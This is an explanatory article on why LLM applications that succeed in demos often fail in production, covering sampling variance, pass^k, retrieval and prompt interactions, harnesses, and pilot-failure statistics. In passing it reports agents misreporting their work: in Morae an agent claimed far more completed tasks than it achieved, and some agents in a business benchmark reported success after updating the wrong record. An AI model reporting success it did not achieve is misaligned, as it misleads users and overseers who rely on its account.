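# From demo to production: why it is hard to tell whether applications built on language models serve their users

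## What is an LLM application, and what does it mean to evaluate one?

A large language model, or LLM, is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. An LLM application is a product built around such a model, such as a chatbot on a shop's website, a tool that writes up a doctor's conversation with a patient, or an assistant that edits code. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study with nineteen people who make such products, defines evaluation as the process by which a team assesses whether a system is fit for its product's intended goals.

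It is hard to tell whether an LLM application serves its users. An application can handle every request its makers try in a demonstration and still fail the people who rely on it each day. Its behaviour depends on a model, documents, instructions and ordinary code acting together, and many of its answers cannot be checked against a single correct version.

One example of an LLM application is a support assistant for an imaginary online shop that sells kitchen goods. Its design is ordinary. Customers type into a chat window, and the assistant answers from the shop's policy documents. It can also look up orders and issue refunds of up to $100 without involving staff. The shop lets customers return unwanted goods within 30 days of delivery, and it refunds faulty goods for up to a year.

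### One request, step by step

A customer writes that the kettle from order 4417 has stopped heating, and asks for a refund.

The model receives much more than this message. Ordinary code around the model, called the harness, first assembles everything the model will read, which developers call the context. The context begins with the system prompt, standing instructions that the developer sends with every user's request. The system prompt in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated customer service, is a few lines long: the model is a customer service agent, it must always follow the policy pasted below, and at each turn it may send the user a message or make a tool call, but not both.

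The next step is retrieval. Sending every policy document with every message would be slow and expensive, so the harness searches the documents and adds the few passages that look most relevant. Some search methods match words, while others compare numerical representations of meaning, which lets "stopped heating" turn up a passage about faulty goods. Here the search finds both of the shop's rules. If it had found only the 30-day rule, the assistant might well have given the customer a polite but incorrect refusal.

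The harness now calls the model, which returns a short piece of structured text: `{"tool": "lookup_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "4417"}}`. This text is a tool call, and a tool is a function in ordinary software that the model can invoke by producing such text. The model can't access the order database itself, so the harness reads the tool call, runs the lookup and adds the result to the context (one kettle, $45, delivered 36 days ago). The harness calls the model again, and this time the model outputs a tool call for a $45 refund. A few lines of code check that the amount is under $100, and the payment system sends the money. A last call to the model produces the message that the customer sees, which explains the rule on faulty goods.

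An application that takes several steps and uses tools to finish a task is an agent. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, write one round of the loop like this:

Sᵣ → Yᵣ → Aᵣ → Oᵣ → Sᵣ₊₁

Sᵣ is the state at round r: the user's goal, the conversation so far, the retrieved passages, the available tools and the condition of the outside world, such as the contents of the order database. Yᵣ is the text the model generates, Aᵣ is the action the harness extracts from that text, and Oᵣ is what the action returns. Yᵣ, Aᵣ and Oᵣ all become part of the state for the next round. The kettle example takes three rounds, and the full record of them, including the retrieved passages and tool calls, is called the trace, very little of which is visible to the customer.

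Real support work can require much more reading than this. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank with 698 documents, and the average task requires 18.6 of them and about 9.5 tool calls. In one example, a customer who has lost a wallet asks to freeze a bank card, but the card's policy and the customer's transaction history require the agent to cancel it instead.

### Why the same request can bring different replies

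Suppose another customer sends the same message about an identical kettle. The assistant may do something else.

Part of the reason lies in how a language model produces text. It works in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For each token in its vocabulary, which usually runs to tens or hundreds of thousands, the model computes a score for how well that token would come next. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

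pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which the developer sets. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the new token to the context and repeats the calculation for the next one.

Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case that fits the support assistant closely. After a refund message, four tokens are possible, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probabilities depend on the temperature:

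| First step | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate to a person | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask a question | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At a temperature of 1, then, more than a third of runs would begin with something other than looking up the order. About one in fifty would begin with a refusal. (A real model would spell out each action in several tokens, but a single different token is enough to change the action.)

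Outputs still vary in practice when developers set the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the token with the highest score. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to how servers batch many users' requests together. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order matters because computers round as they add: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and the outputs may differ increasingly from there.

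Runs can also differ for reasons unrelated to the arithmetic. Someone at the shop may edit the refund policy, the order database may time out, or the model's supplier may update the model, sometimes without an explicit version number, as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out. A difference between runs can decide whether the support assistant's customer gets the $45, whereas in a chatbot that only answers questions it may only change the wording.

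### Tasks, trials and graders

To test the assistant, its developers need to write down cases like the kettle. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has useful terms for this. A task is one test case, with inputs and success criteria. For the kettle, the inputs are the customer's message, the order record and the policy documents. Success means that the payment records show a $45 refund and no other changes, and that the reply explains the decision correctly. A trial is one attempt at a task. Developers run several trials of each task because outputs vary.

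A grader is whatever scores the result. It can be code that checks the payment records, or a support manager who reads the reply and judges whether a customer would understand it. A language model can also judge the reply. It is then called an LLM judge, and it often works from a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Anthropic's guide sketches a refund task that uses several graders. Code checks the status of the ticket and the refund, and whether the agent verified the customer's identity, stayed within a $100 limit, and finished within ten turns. An LLM judge checks whether the reply shows empathy, gives a clear explanation, and is supported by the policy text the agent looked up.

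An assistant can send a message about a refund that does not exist in the payment system, so the reply and the outcome need separate checks. *τ-bench* (2024), the predecessor of the two simulated customer service benchmarks above, therefore scores an agent on both the final state of the database and its messages to the user.

In Anthropic's guide, the evaluation harness is the code that runs the tasks, records the traces and adds up the scores. It is separate from the harness that runs the assistant. Offline evaluation uses stored or simulated cases. Developers can repeat it after every change to catch regressions, which are drops in quality caused by the change. Online evaluation measures what happens with real users, for example how many customers come back the next day with the same problem.

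### The model's score and the application's score

Companies that release new models usually publish their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. Many of these resemble school or university exams, with clear right answers. They are a form of model-level evaluation: they test the language model by itself. System-level evaluation tests the whole application in its context of use. (The interview study by van der Maden and colleagues has "product-level" for the same thing.)

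*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews definitions from the academic literature and from more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and their architecture, and that a system consists of one or more models plus an interface and the configuration that connects the parts. By these definitions, the shop's system prompt and its store of policy documents are part of the system, while the customer's message is input and belongs to neither the model nor the system. The EU's AI Act (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*) similarly treats a model as an essential component of an AI system that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. The European Commission's guidance on the Act adds that an agent will typically count as a system, since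 it usually has an interface of some kind.

Suppose two shops build assistants on the same model. One keeps its policy documents up to date, while the other has left last year's refund rules in its search index. The model's benchmark score is the same for both, but only the first shop's assistant gives customers the right answer about refunds. The score doesn't reflect this difference because the benchmark used its own questions and instructions and involved neither shop's documents, tools or customers.

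Developers can still use benchmarks to rule out models that are plainly too weak before building anything. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, says that automated benchmarks are common and can be particularly useful when time, expertise or resources are short, but that they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

In the report on its pilot programme for testing AI applications, NIST (2025) uses "model testing" to mean running a fixed set of prompts through an application, and "field testing" to mean having people use the application in realistic settings. Both methods test the whole application, so both count as system-level evaluation, despite the name "model testing". However, a fixed set of prompts leaves out most of the context of use, which NIST defines broadly to include users, their goals and tasks, their resources, and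 their technical, physical, social and organisational surroundings.

### Constructs, measurements, metrics and criteria

Suppose the shop's manager asks whether the assistant is any good, and the developers answer that it scores 0.88. She learns almost nothing from that number without four more pieces of information, which, according to van der Maden and colleagues, discussions of evaluation often fail to separate.

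The construct is the quality the team wants to know about, which here might be the correctness of refund decisions. A measurement is a procedure that turns the construct into something observable. For example, an experienced member of staff decides 100 past requests under the policy and compares those decisions with the assistant's. A metric is a measurement that yields a number, and the criterion is the standard the number has to meet.

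Say the staff member finds that 40 of the 100 customers were due a refund. The assistant granted 42 refunds, 36 of them to customers who were due one. It therefore paid out six times when it should not have, and turned away four customers with a valid claim. One common metric for such decisions is the F₁ score, which is twice the number of correct refunds, divided by that same figure plus the number of errors of both kinds:

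F₁ = (2 × 36) / (2 × 36 + 6 + 4) = 72 / 82 ≈ 0.88

If the criterion is an F₁ score above 0.95, the assistant fails. But it made the right decision in 90 of 100 cases, so a team that had chosen accuracy as its metric and 0.90 as its threshold would have passed it. F₁ also gives equal weight to a wrongful refund and a wrongful refusal, though the shop or its customers may consider one worse than the other.

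Some measurements never become metrics because they are not numbers. For example, the staff member's written comments on the assistant's tone are evidence about a construct, and may be the most useful evidence the team has.

Helpfulness is harder to define and measure than whether refunds are correct. A team could measure it by how often customers complete what they came to do, by satisfaction scores, or by experts' ratings of the replies, but each captures something different. A customer who receives a refund by mistake will probably be delighted, while one whom the assistant rightly refuses may leave the lowest rating. Satisfaction scores would then count the mistake as a success and the correct decision as a failure, even though they were collected properly.

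A measurement also doesn't determine where to put the threshold. Van der Maden and colleagues treat that as a separate decision, which reflects values about what level of performance is acceptable. In the example above, the assistant refused a refund to four of the 40 customers who were due one. A shop that accepts this result has decided that refusing one valid claim in ten is tolerable.

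## Why does a successful demo say so little about production?

Developers say an application is in production once its intended users rely on it. A demo usually comes earlier, when someone who knows the application shows it to managers, investors or customers with a handful of requests. In an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly, consultants describe what often happens next. A team builds a prototype in about 100 lines of code, its leaders get excited, and the application then turns out to be slow and inconsistent and to make things up. The consultants call this "POC (proof of concept) purgatory" and say they have seen it at dozens of companies. Their example is a composite of several clients, so it illustrates the problem but cannot show how common it is.

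### The presenter chooses the requests

The request about the faulty kettle would make a good demo for the kitchen shop's assistant. The order exists, the customer gives its number, and the policy covers the case. A presenter may pick such a request without meaning to mislead anyone, because the team had requests like it in mind when it built the assistant.

The consultants' composite client had a prototype that answered students' questions from course materials. One of the consultants asked it, "What docs do you have access to?" According to the article, many users ask this and few engineers prepare for it. Retrieval usually fails on this question because the search looks for passages that resemble it, and no passage lists the documents. Changing the system prompt fixed the problem, but only after someone had thought to ask the question.

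Rehearsal makes the selection stronger. Suppose the shop's assistant succeeds 95% of the time on half of all requests (the easy ones) and 30% of the time on the other half (the hard ones), for an overall rate of 62.5%. The presenter tries many requests three times each and keeps those that worked every time. An easy request passes with a probability of 0.95³ ≈ 0.86 and a hard one with a probability of 0.3³ ≈ 0.03, so about 97% of the requests kept are easy. The assistant's success rate on all the requests kept is about 93%. Ten requests drawn at random would all succeed less than 1% of the time (0.625¹⁰), while ten rehearsed ones would all succeed almost half the time (0.93¹⁰).

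### Real requests leave more out

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 real requests for programming work with 1,229 tasks from two versions of SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark that draws on bug reports and feature requests from GitHub. The real requests were opening messages from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. In 88% of them, the user stated the problem and little else ("Server crashes on empty input, fix it" is typical). Only 7% of the benchmark tasks gave so little information. The other benchmark tasks often included steps for reproducing the fault or details of the user's setup.

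Kim and colleagues then used a language model to rewrite 381 benchmark tasks in the style of the real requests, leaving the code and the correct fix unchanged. All seven models they tested did worse, by 6.4 percentage points on average. Missing information had more effect than casual wording, which had little by itself. For bug fixes, stating what the program should do instead raised success rates by 8 points, but only about 5% of real requests included this. The seven models did not include the strongest ones from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which may be better at guessing what a user left out. Each agent also received only one message, whereas a real user could have answered questions.

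Few agents ask such questions, though. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer on behalf of simulated users. On information-finding tasks, where these users most often left requirements unsaid, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model did so in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24% were about something the user had omitted, while 53% were about something the user had already stated.

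The gap can be much larger with real people. In *Morae* (2025), participants gave an agent 576 feasible requests to carry out on websites. The agent reported completing 484 but had completed only 189 correctly. The requests were underspecified in 107 cases, for example when someone asked for the "best chocolate" without saying what "best" meant.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes a randomised study in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios using either a language model or any source they chose. The models alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than the control group. Neither standard medical benchmarks nor simulated patients had predicted this. A demo in which a doctor types in a well-organised case history would also have missed the problem. The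 models tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

### What ten successes can support

Suppose that the shop does better than most presenters and draws ten requests at random from its real customers' messages. The assistant handles all ten correctly. If its true success rate is p, the probability of this happening is p¹⁰. Setting that probability to 5% gives a lower bound on p:

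p = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74

Ten straight successes in a demo don't rule out an assistant that fails one customer in four. An assistant with a true success rate below 74% would produce such a streak less than one time in twenty, so statisticians call 74% the 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate.

The shop needs many more trials to support a higher success rate. A rate of 95% takes 59 trials without a failure, and a rate of 99% takes 299, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. If the assistant fails once, the shop needs 473 trials in total for the 99% rate, with no second failure.

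The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the requests are a random sample of those the assistant will receive. An ordinary demo satisfies neither condition. Three hundred flawless runs of the kettle request would support a claim only about that request.

### The same task, tried again

Two metrics describe what happens when an agent attempts the same task several times. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. For a task on which each trial succeeds independently with probability p, they are:

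pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three trials (pass@3) is about 98%, but its chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3) is 0.75³, or about 42%. A presenter who can start again after a bad answer needs only one success, whereas a customer who contacts the shop three times expects a correct answer each time.

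To estimate pass^k for a task from n trials with c successes, *AgentWorld* (2026) uses the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. With eight successes in ten trials, the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience, but ten trials are too few to support that interpretation. If the true success rate is 80%, the chance is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. Ten trials can produce only four estimates of pass^8: 100%, 20%, 2.2% and zero. Developers who want a stable estimate need many more trials than k.

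Researchers often run too few trials as well. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises the many papers that report only pass@1, the average success rate, often from a single run.

τ-bench introduced pass^k in 2024. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, completed fewer than half of the benchmark's customer service tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. The newest comparable results come from Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, who ran 18 models on 507 business tasks, with 20 trials of each. A language model played the user, and code checked the final state of the records. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on customer-management software, with three trials of each task.

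| Model | Source | Trials per task | Average success rate | Tasks passed in every trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Li and colleagues | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | Li and colleagues | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Li and colleagues | 20 | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | *CRM-Agent-Bench* | 3 | 85.5% | 78.2% |

Claude Opus 5's successes were concentrated in certain tasks. It passed 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts and averaged about 36% on the rest. If its average success rate of 66.5% had applied equally to every task, it would almost never have passed one 20 times in a row (0.665²⁰ is about 0.03%). Qwen3.8-27B is much less predictable. It passed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time, so a demo of any of the remaining 78% or so could have succeeded or failed.

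Stable averages can hide this kind of variation. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 of the 555 tasks in both the second and third rounds of *CRM-Agent-Bench*, but 30 tasks changed outcome between those rounds, 15 in each direction.

Other failures happen every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of a set of analytical tasks. On one group of tasks, 11 of 13 agents failed every task at least once in three attempts, and the analysis found the same failures recurring. Repeating a task can show that a success was unreliable, but testers can find these recurring failures only by trying a wider range of tasks.

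Whether agents are becoming more consistent depends partly on the metric. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, and on a subset of τ-bench's airline tasks. They used a subset because earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50 tasks. For each task they computed (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. This score is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The score remained low across all the models, and a broader reliability score improved only slightly over 24 months.

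*BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for work on business software, points to faster progress. Claude Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 by 5.3 percentage points on average success at fixing bugs, and by 11.9 points on pass^5. Some of that difference is arithmetic, since raising a task's success rate from 90% to 95% lifts its pass^5 from 59% to 77%. The formula from Rabanser and colleagues also treats an agent that always fails a task as perfectly consistent, so the agent loses points if it starts solving that task half the time. Pass^k is the more relevant measure for the shop's customers, who gain nothing from an assistant that fails consistently.

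Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Some models handled the new wording well, while others performed noticeably worse. Kim and colleagues found that style had only small effects in coding, so sensitivity to wording probably depends on the model and the kind of work.

### How errors add up over several steps

An agent may need to get ten steps right to finish a task. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and a single error ruins the task, its chance of finishing is:

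0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If an agent succeeds at each step 95% of the time and errors are independent, it will fail about 40% of ten-step tasks, even though a demo of any one step would look nearly perfect. To finish 95% of those tasks, it would need a success rate of about 99.5% at each step. Anthropic warns in its guide that mistakes can compound, and this is one reason teams often limit deployed agents to a few steps.

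However, the formula assumes that steps fail independently, and often they don't. An agent that misreads the customer's message may then get every later step wrong. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 5% of tasks go wrong at every step and the rest contain no errors. Each step still succeeds 95% of the time, and so does the whole task. The formula also assumes that the agent never repairs an error. If it repairs four out of five errors before they do damage, the effective success rate per step rises to 99%, and about 90% of ten-step tasks succeed.

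The results from Li and colleagues allow a rough check. The success rates below are averages over 14 models, leaving out the ones they had trained themselves on such tasks:

| Type of work | Average actions per task | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 4.4 | 58.8% |
| Auto insurance | 4.7 | 33.2% |
| Consulting firm's IT and HR support | 5.8 | 36.2% |
| Bank's internal IT support | 6.7 | 37.4% |
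| Travel and hotel booking | 8.8 | 39.6% |

Booking tasks took nearly twice as many actions as insurance tasks, yet agents completed more of them. The number of actions is therefore a poor predictor of success across the two types of task. But the types also differ in their policies and tools, so errors may still compound within each type.

The evidence on recovery is mixed. On average, Li and colleagues traced 80% of failed trials mainly to tool problems from which the agent did not recover, such as a lookup that found nothing. For GPT-6 Astra, the share was 97%. Some agents carried on as if the action had worked. This is what we would expect if errors compound, but the figures cover only failed trials and so leave out the errors that agents repaired on the way to a success. When Rabanser and colleagues deliberately introduced faults such as failed connections, most models lost little accuracy.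 Agents seem better at retrying a broken connection than at noticing that they have searched for the wrong customer.

### People watching a demo forgive mistakes

During a demo, the presenter can rephrase a question or explain away an odd answer, and no customer is relying on the result. Rabanser and colleagues draw a similar distinction between agents that assist people and agents that act alone. A programmer who reviews a coding assistant's work can catch its mistakes, which helps explain why such tools spread despite being unreliable. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as a customer service agent whose decisions take effect immediately.

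Some mistakes are also hard to see. The agent in *Morae* reported success far more often than it succeeded. Li and colleagues found that many failed trials ended normally after valid changes to the records, and some agents updated the wrong record while reporting success. An audience that sees only the chat window would count these failures as successes. Neither source measured how often real audiences miss such errors.

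### The statistics on failed pilots

Many articles about AI in business cite the claim that 95% of pilots fail. The claim comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report that the NANDA project at MIT's Media Lab released in August 2025. Estrada (2025), in *MIT report*, wrote in Fortune that nearly all corporate pilots had stalled early. Days later, Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) explained that traders had taken the report as a judgment of AI as a whole, which was not quite what its research had found.

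For AI tools built for a specific task, a chart in the NANDA report shows 60% of organisations investigating them, 20% running a pilot and 5% implementing them successfully. In *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, Raynovich (2025) complains that the report does not make clear whether the 5% refers to the same organisations as the other two figures or only to those that ran pilots. If all three percentages refer to the same organisations, 5 out of every 20 that ran a pilot succeeded, and the failure rate is 75%. The rate is 95% only if the 5% refers to the organisations that ran pilots. For general-purpose language models, the same chart gives a success figure of 40%.

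The definition of success was also strict. Wharton professor Kevin Werbach, quoted by Raynovich, points out that a tool had to have a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A pilot with modest benefits would count as a failure. Werbach could not find the basis for the 95% figure and called on NANDA to release its data or retract the report. The report mentions 52 interviews but gives few details about who took part.

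Neither side is impartial. NANDA develops technology for AI agents, and Raynovich argues that this gave it an agenda. His own firm maintains a database of more than 130 corporate AI projects, which he admits favours successes. His criticisms of the arithmetic and the missing data still hold, but his examples don't establish a better failure rate.

More recently, *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) reported that only 12% of AI proofs of concept at the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie came into wide use. One company's rate is weak evidence about others, and a low rate isn't always bad, because a cheap trial is useful if it leads a company to drop a poor idea.

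McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), is much larger, with 1,719 respondents questioned in May and June. Only 37% said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, though 80% said it had improved their own productivity. The survey covers 97 countries, and McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of global GDP, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. But these are respondents' own estimates, and the profit figure concerns a whole organisation's use of AI, so the remaining 63% can't be read as a failure rate for applications. An assistant might serve its users very well and still save too little money for anyone to notice in the accounts.

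None of these figures measures how many applications failed because their makers evaluated them badly. Lorica found that reaching production often depended on cleaning up data, documenting processes and improving internal software. In McKinsey's survey, one respondent in five said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

One result in the survey seems to favour evaluation. Respondents who reported the largest gains from AI were about twice as likely as others to say that their organisation had a defined process for measuring the impact of its AI projects. But there were only 92 of these respondents, and their organisations also spent more on AI, had more committed leaders and were far more likely to have redesigned how people worked. A company can also measure a project's effect on costs without checking whether the application's answers are right. To isolate the effect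 of evaluation, researchers would need to compare similar projects that differed mainly in how their teams tested them.

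## How do the model, retrieval, prompts and surrounding code combine to produce an output?

The parts of an LLM application depend on one another, so improving one can make the answers worse. They all affect the context the model reads, and different models respond differently to the same context.

### What the model reads limits what it can answer

A model gets information from two sources, its training and its context. It learned nothing about the kitchen shop's refund rules in training, so it can apply them reliably only if retrieval supplies the right passage. Without the passage, it can still guess, and it will sometimes be right because many shops have similar rules.

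Suppose retrieval finds the needed passage for 90% of requests. The model answers correctly 95% of the time when it has the passage and 20% of the time when it doesn't. The assistant's overall success rate is:

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.875

The developers notice that one request in ten lacks its passage, so they set the search to return more passages each time. Retrieval now succeeds for 96% of requests. But the right passage arrives among more passages on similar subjects, and the model answers correctly from it only 86% of the time:

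0.96 × 0.86 + 0.04 × 0.20 ≈ 0.834

The change cut failed searches by more than half, yet wrong answers rose from 12.5% to 16.6%. Better searching raised the share of correct answers by 4.5 percentage points, because 6% of requests went from a 20% chance of a correct answer to a 95% chance, but poorer reading lowered it by 8.6 points. Wrong answers would have stayed at 12.5% if the model had answered correctly about 90.3% of the time when it had the passage. Developers who measured only the search would have counted the change as a success.

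*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found a similar pattern in a real system that used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the usual name for answering from retrieved passages. Returning more passages made it more likely that the right one was among them, but did not consistently improve the answers. The paper also points out that failures can begin before retrieval. If the shop's software garbles the rule on faulty goods when it loads the policy documents, no search setting will recover it.

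### Why extra passages can mislead

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how much an irrelevant passage misleads a model. They gave the model a question and one passage that did not contain the answer, with instructions to output "NO-RESPONSE" in such cases. The passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

DE = 1 − p(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

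They then tested seven models on the passage that contained the answer, both alone and with one irrelevant passage added. With the right passage alone, the models answered between 78.5% and 84.1% of questions correctly. Adding a passage with a distracting effect above 0.8 lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 percentage points, while adding one with an effect below 0.2 lowered it by at most 5.4. In one example, a small model correctly named the film that featured the song "On the Road Again", but switched to a different film after reading a passage that mentioned the second film as a popular misconception.

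Better search software returned irrelevant passages that were more distracting. Those near the top of the results misled models most, and adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the results, increased the effect. Models are more likely to mistake a passage for an answer when it resembles one closely enough to rank highly. Better search also finds the right passage more often, so the net effect depends on whether that benefit outweighs the added distraction. All seven models tested date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so newer ones may be harder to distract.

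An agent that searches several times can also build on an early mistake. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) tested models on chemistry questions that needed several searches. In some runs, the searches settled on a similar but wrong family of compounds and kept returning to it. Accuracy averaged 30.9% in those runs and 84.8% in the others. This mistake may have been more common on harder questions, in which case it explains only part of the gap.

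### When better retrieval does improve the answers

Researchers disagree about how closely answer quality follows retrieval quality. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Replacing the component that matches questions to passages raised retrieval precision, the share of retrieved passages that were relevant, from 27.0% to 39.6%, but the share of key facts that appeared in the answers stayed at about 12.5%. In another comparison, answers contained more key facts without retrieval (32.8%) than with either of two search methods (27.9% and 26.8%). *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) also found, for questions about AI policy, that better retrieval scores did not reliably lead to better answers.

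By contrast, *Beyond Relevance* (2026) found that retrieval metrics reliably predicted output quality, though less well in more complex systems. Its metrics counted "nuggets", the individual facts a good answer should contain. The precision metric in *MAM-AI* gave credit for passages on the right topic, even if they lacked the facts the answer needed. This difference could explain some of the disagreement.

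How much retrieval helps also depends on what the model already knows. *RARE* (2026) finds that accuracy depends on retrieval quality, the model's ability to use what it reads, and the knowledge it gained in training. These correspond to the 90%, 95% and 20% in the shop's calculation. For the shop's private refund rules, finding the right passage raises accuracy from 20% to 95%, a gain of 75 points. The gain may be small for general medical facts that the model has already learned. Retrieval was the most important of the three factors in *RARE*, where accuracy was far higher when retrieval found all the needed passages.

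### Wording and format

Each token's score depends on everything in the context, so rewording an instruction can change the scores even if its meaning stays the same. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy refund case, looking up the order scored 2.5 and escalating to a person scored 1.35. If a new sentence in the system prompt raised the score for escalating to 2.5 as well, the assistant would look up the order first in 44% of runs at a temperature of 1, down from 64%.

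The largest reported effects of changing a prompt come from older studies. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat were 45 points apart. *Promptception* (2025) cites another 2024 result, in which formatting alone changed performance by up to 40%.

Small changes to a prompt can still change a model's output. A 2025 study cited in *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) found that trivial variations, such as different labels for the answer options, could make models change their answers more than 70% of the time. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models identical data on gene activity and asked for a ranked list of 20 genes, using two prompts with similar meanings. For some models the two lists were nearly the same, while for others they had almost nothing in common. Yet repeating either prompt could produce very stable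 lists. A shop that runs the kettle request 20 times and gets the same decision each time therefore can't conclude that a small edit to its system prompt would leave the decision unchanged.

*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tested 58 prompts on six models that rated research for originality, rigour and significance. The model usually mattered more than the prompt. But with Llama 4 Scout, a minority of the prompts produced ratings much closer to the reference scores than the rest did.

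*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that models followed stated requirements less accurately as the number of requirements grew, and that the effect was stronger in smaller models. So if developers write every requirement into the system prompt, a new line about tone could make an assistant slightly worse at applying the refund policy.

### What the harness keeps and what it drops

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared three harnesses for coding agents: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. At every step, Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions, OpenCode about 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent about 800. Claude Code and OpenCode condense the earlier part of a conversation when it grows too long. Mini-SWE-agent does not, so a trial ends when the conversation no longer fits in the model's context window, the most text the model can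 read at once. In one run with Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of 45 trials ended this way, though mostly on tasks that the other two harnesses also failed.

A smaller design choice, how the harness handles a response that is cut off, seems to have done more damage. All three harnesses limit the length of a single model response. When Claude Code's limit cut off a response from Qwen3.8-27B, the harness prompted the model to continue. OpenCode did not, and 34 of its trials ended with a cut-off response. Of those, 33 failed. On a set of 445 tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 percentage points below the other two harnesses. Raising the limit helped, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

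Two studies found that an agent's results depend more on the model than on the harness. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs without changing anything. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning an identical setup, while switching model changed 26%. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that, across benchmarks, the model's effects covered a range about five times as wide as the harness's. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), however, reports a large gap between harnesses: Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a coding benchmark in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Liu and Han object that almost all such comparisons rest on a single run, and that ten identical runs can differ by as much as 6 points.

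The exceptions in Liu and Han's results depended on which harness was paired with which model. OpenCode, which did badly with Qwen3.8-27B, beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The three harnesses may also have similar averages because they are all mature products. A harness that a shop's developers wrote last month could have much cruder faults. In an earlier comparison that Liu and Han cite, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

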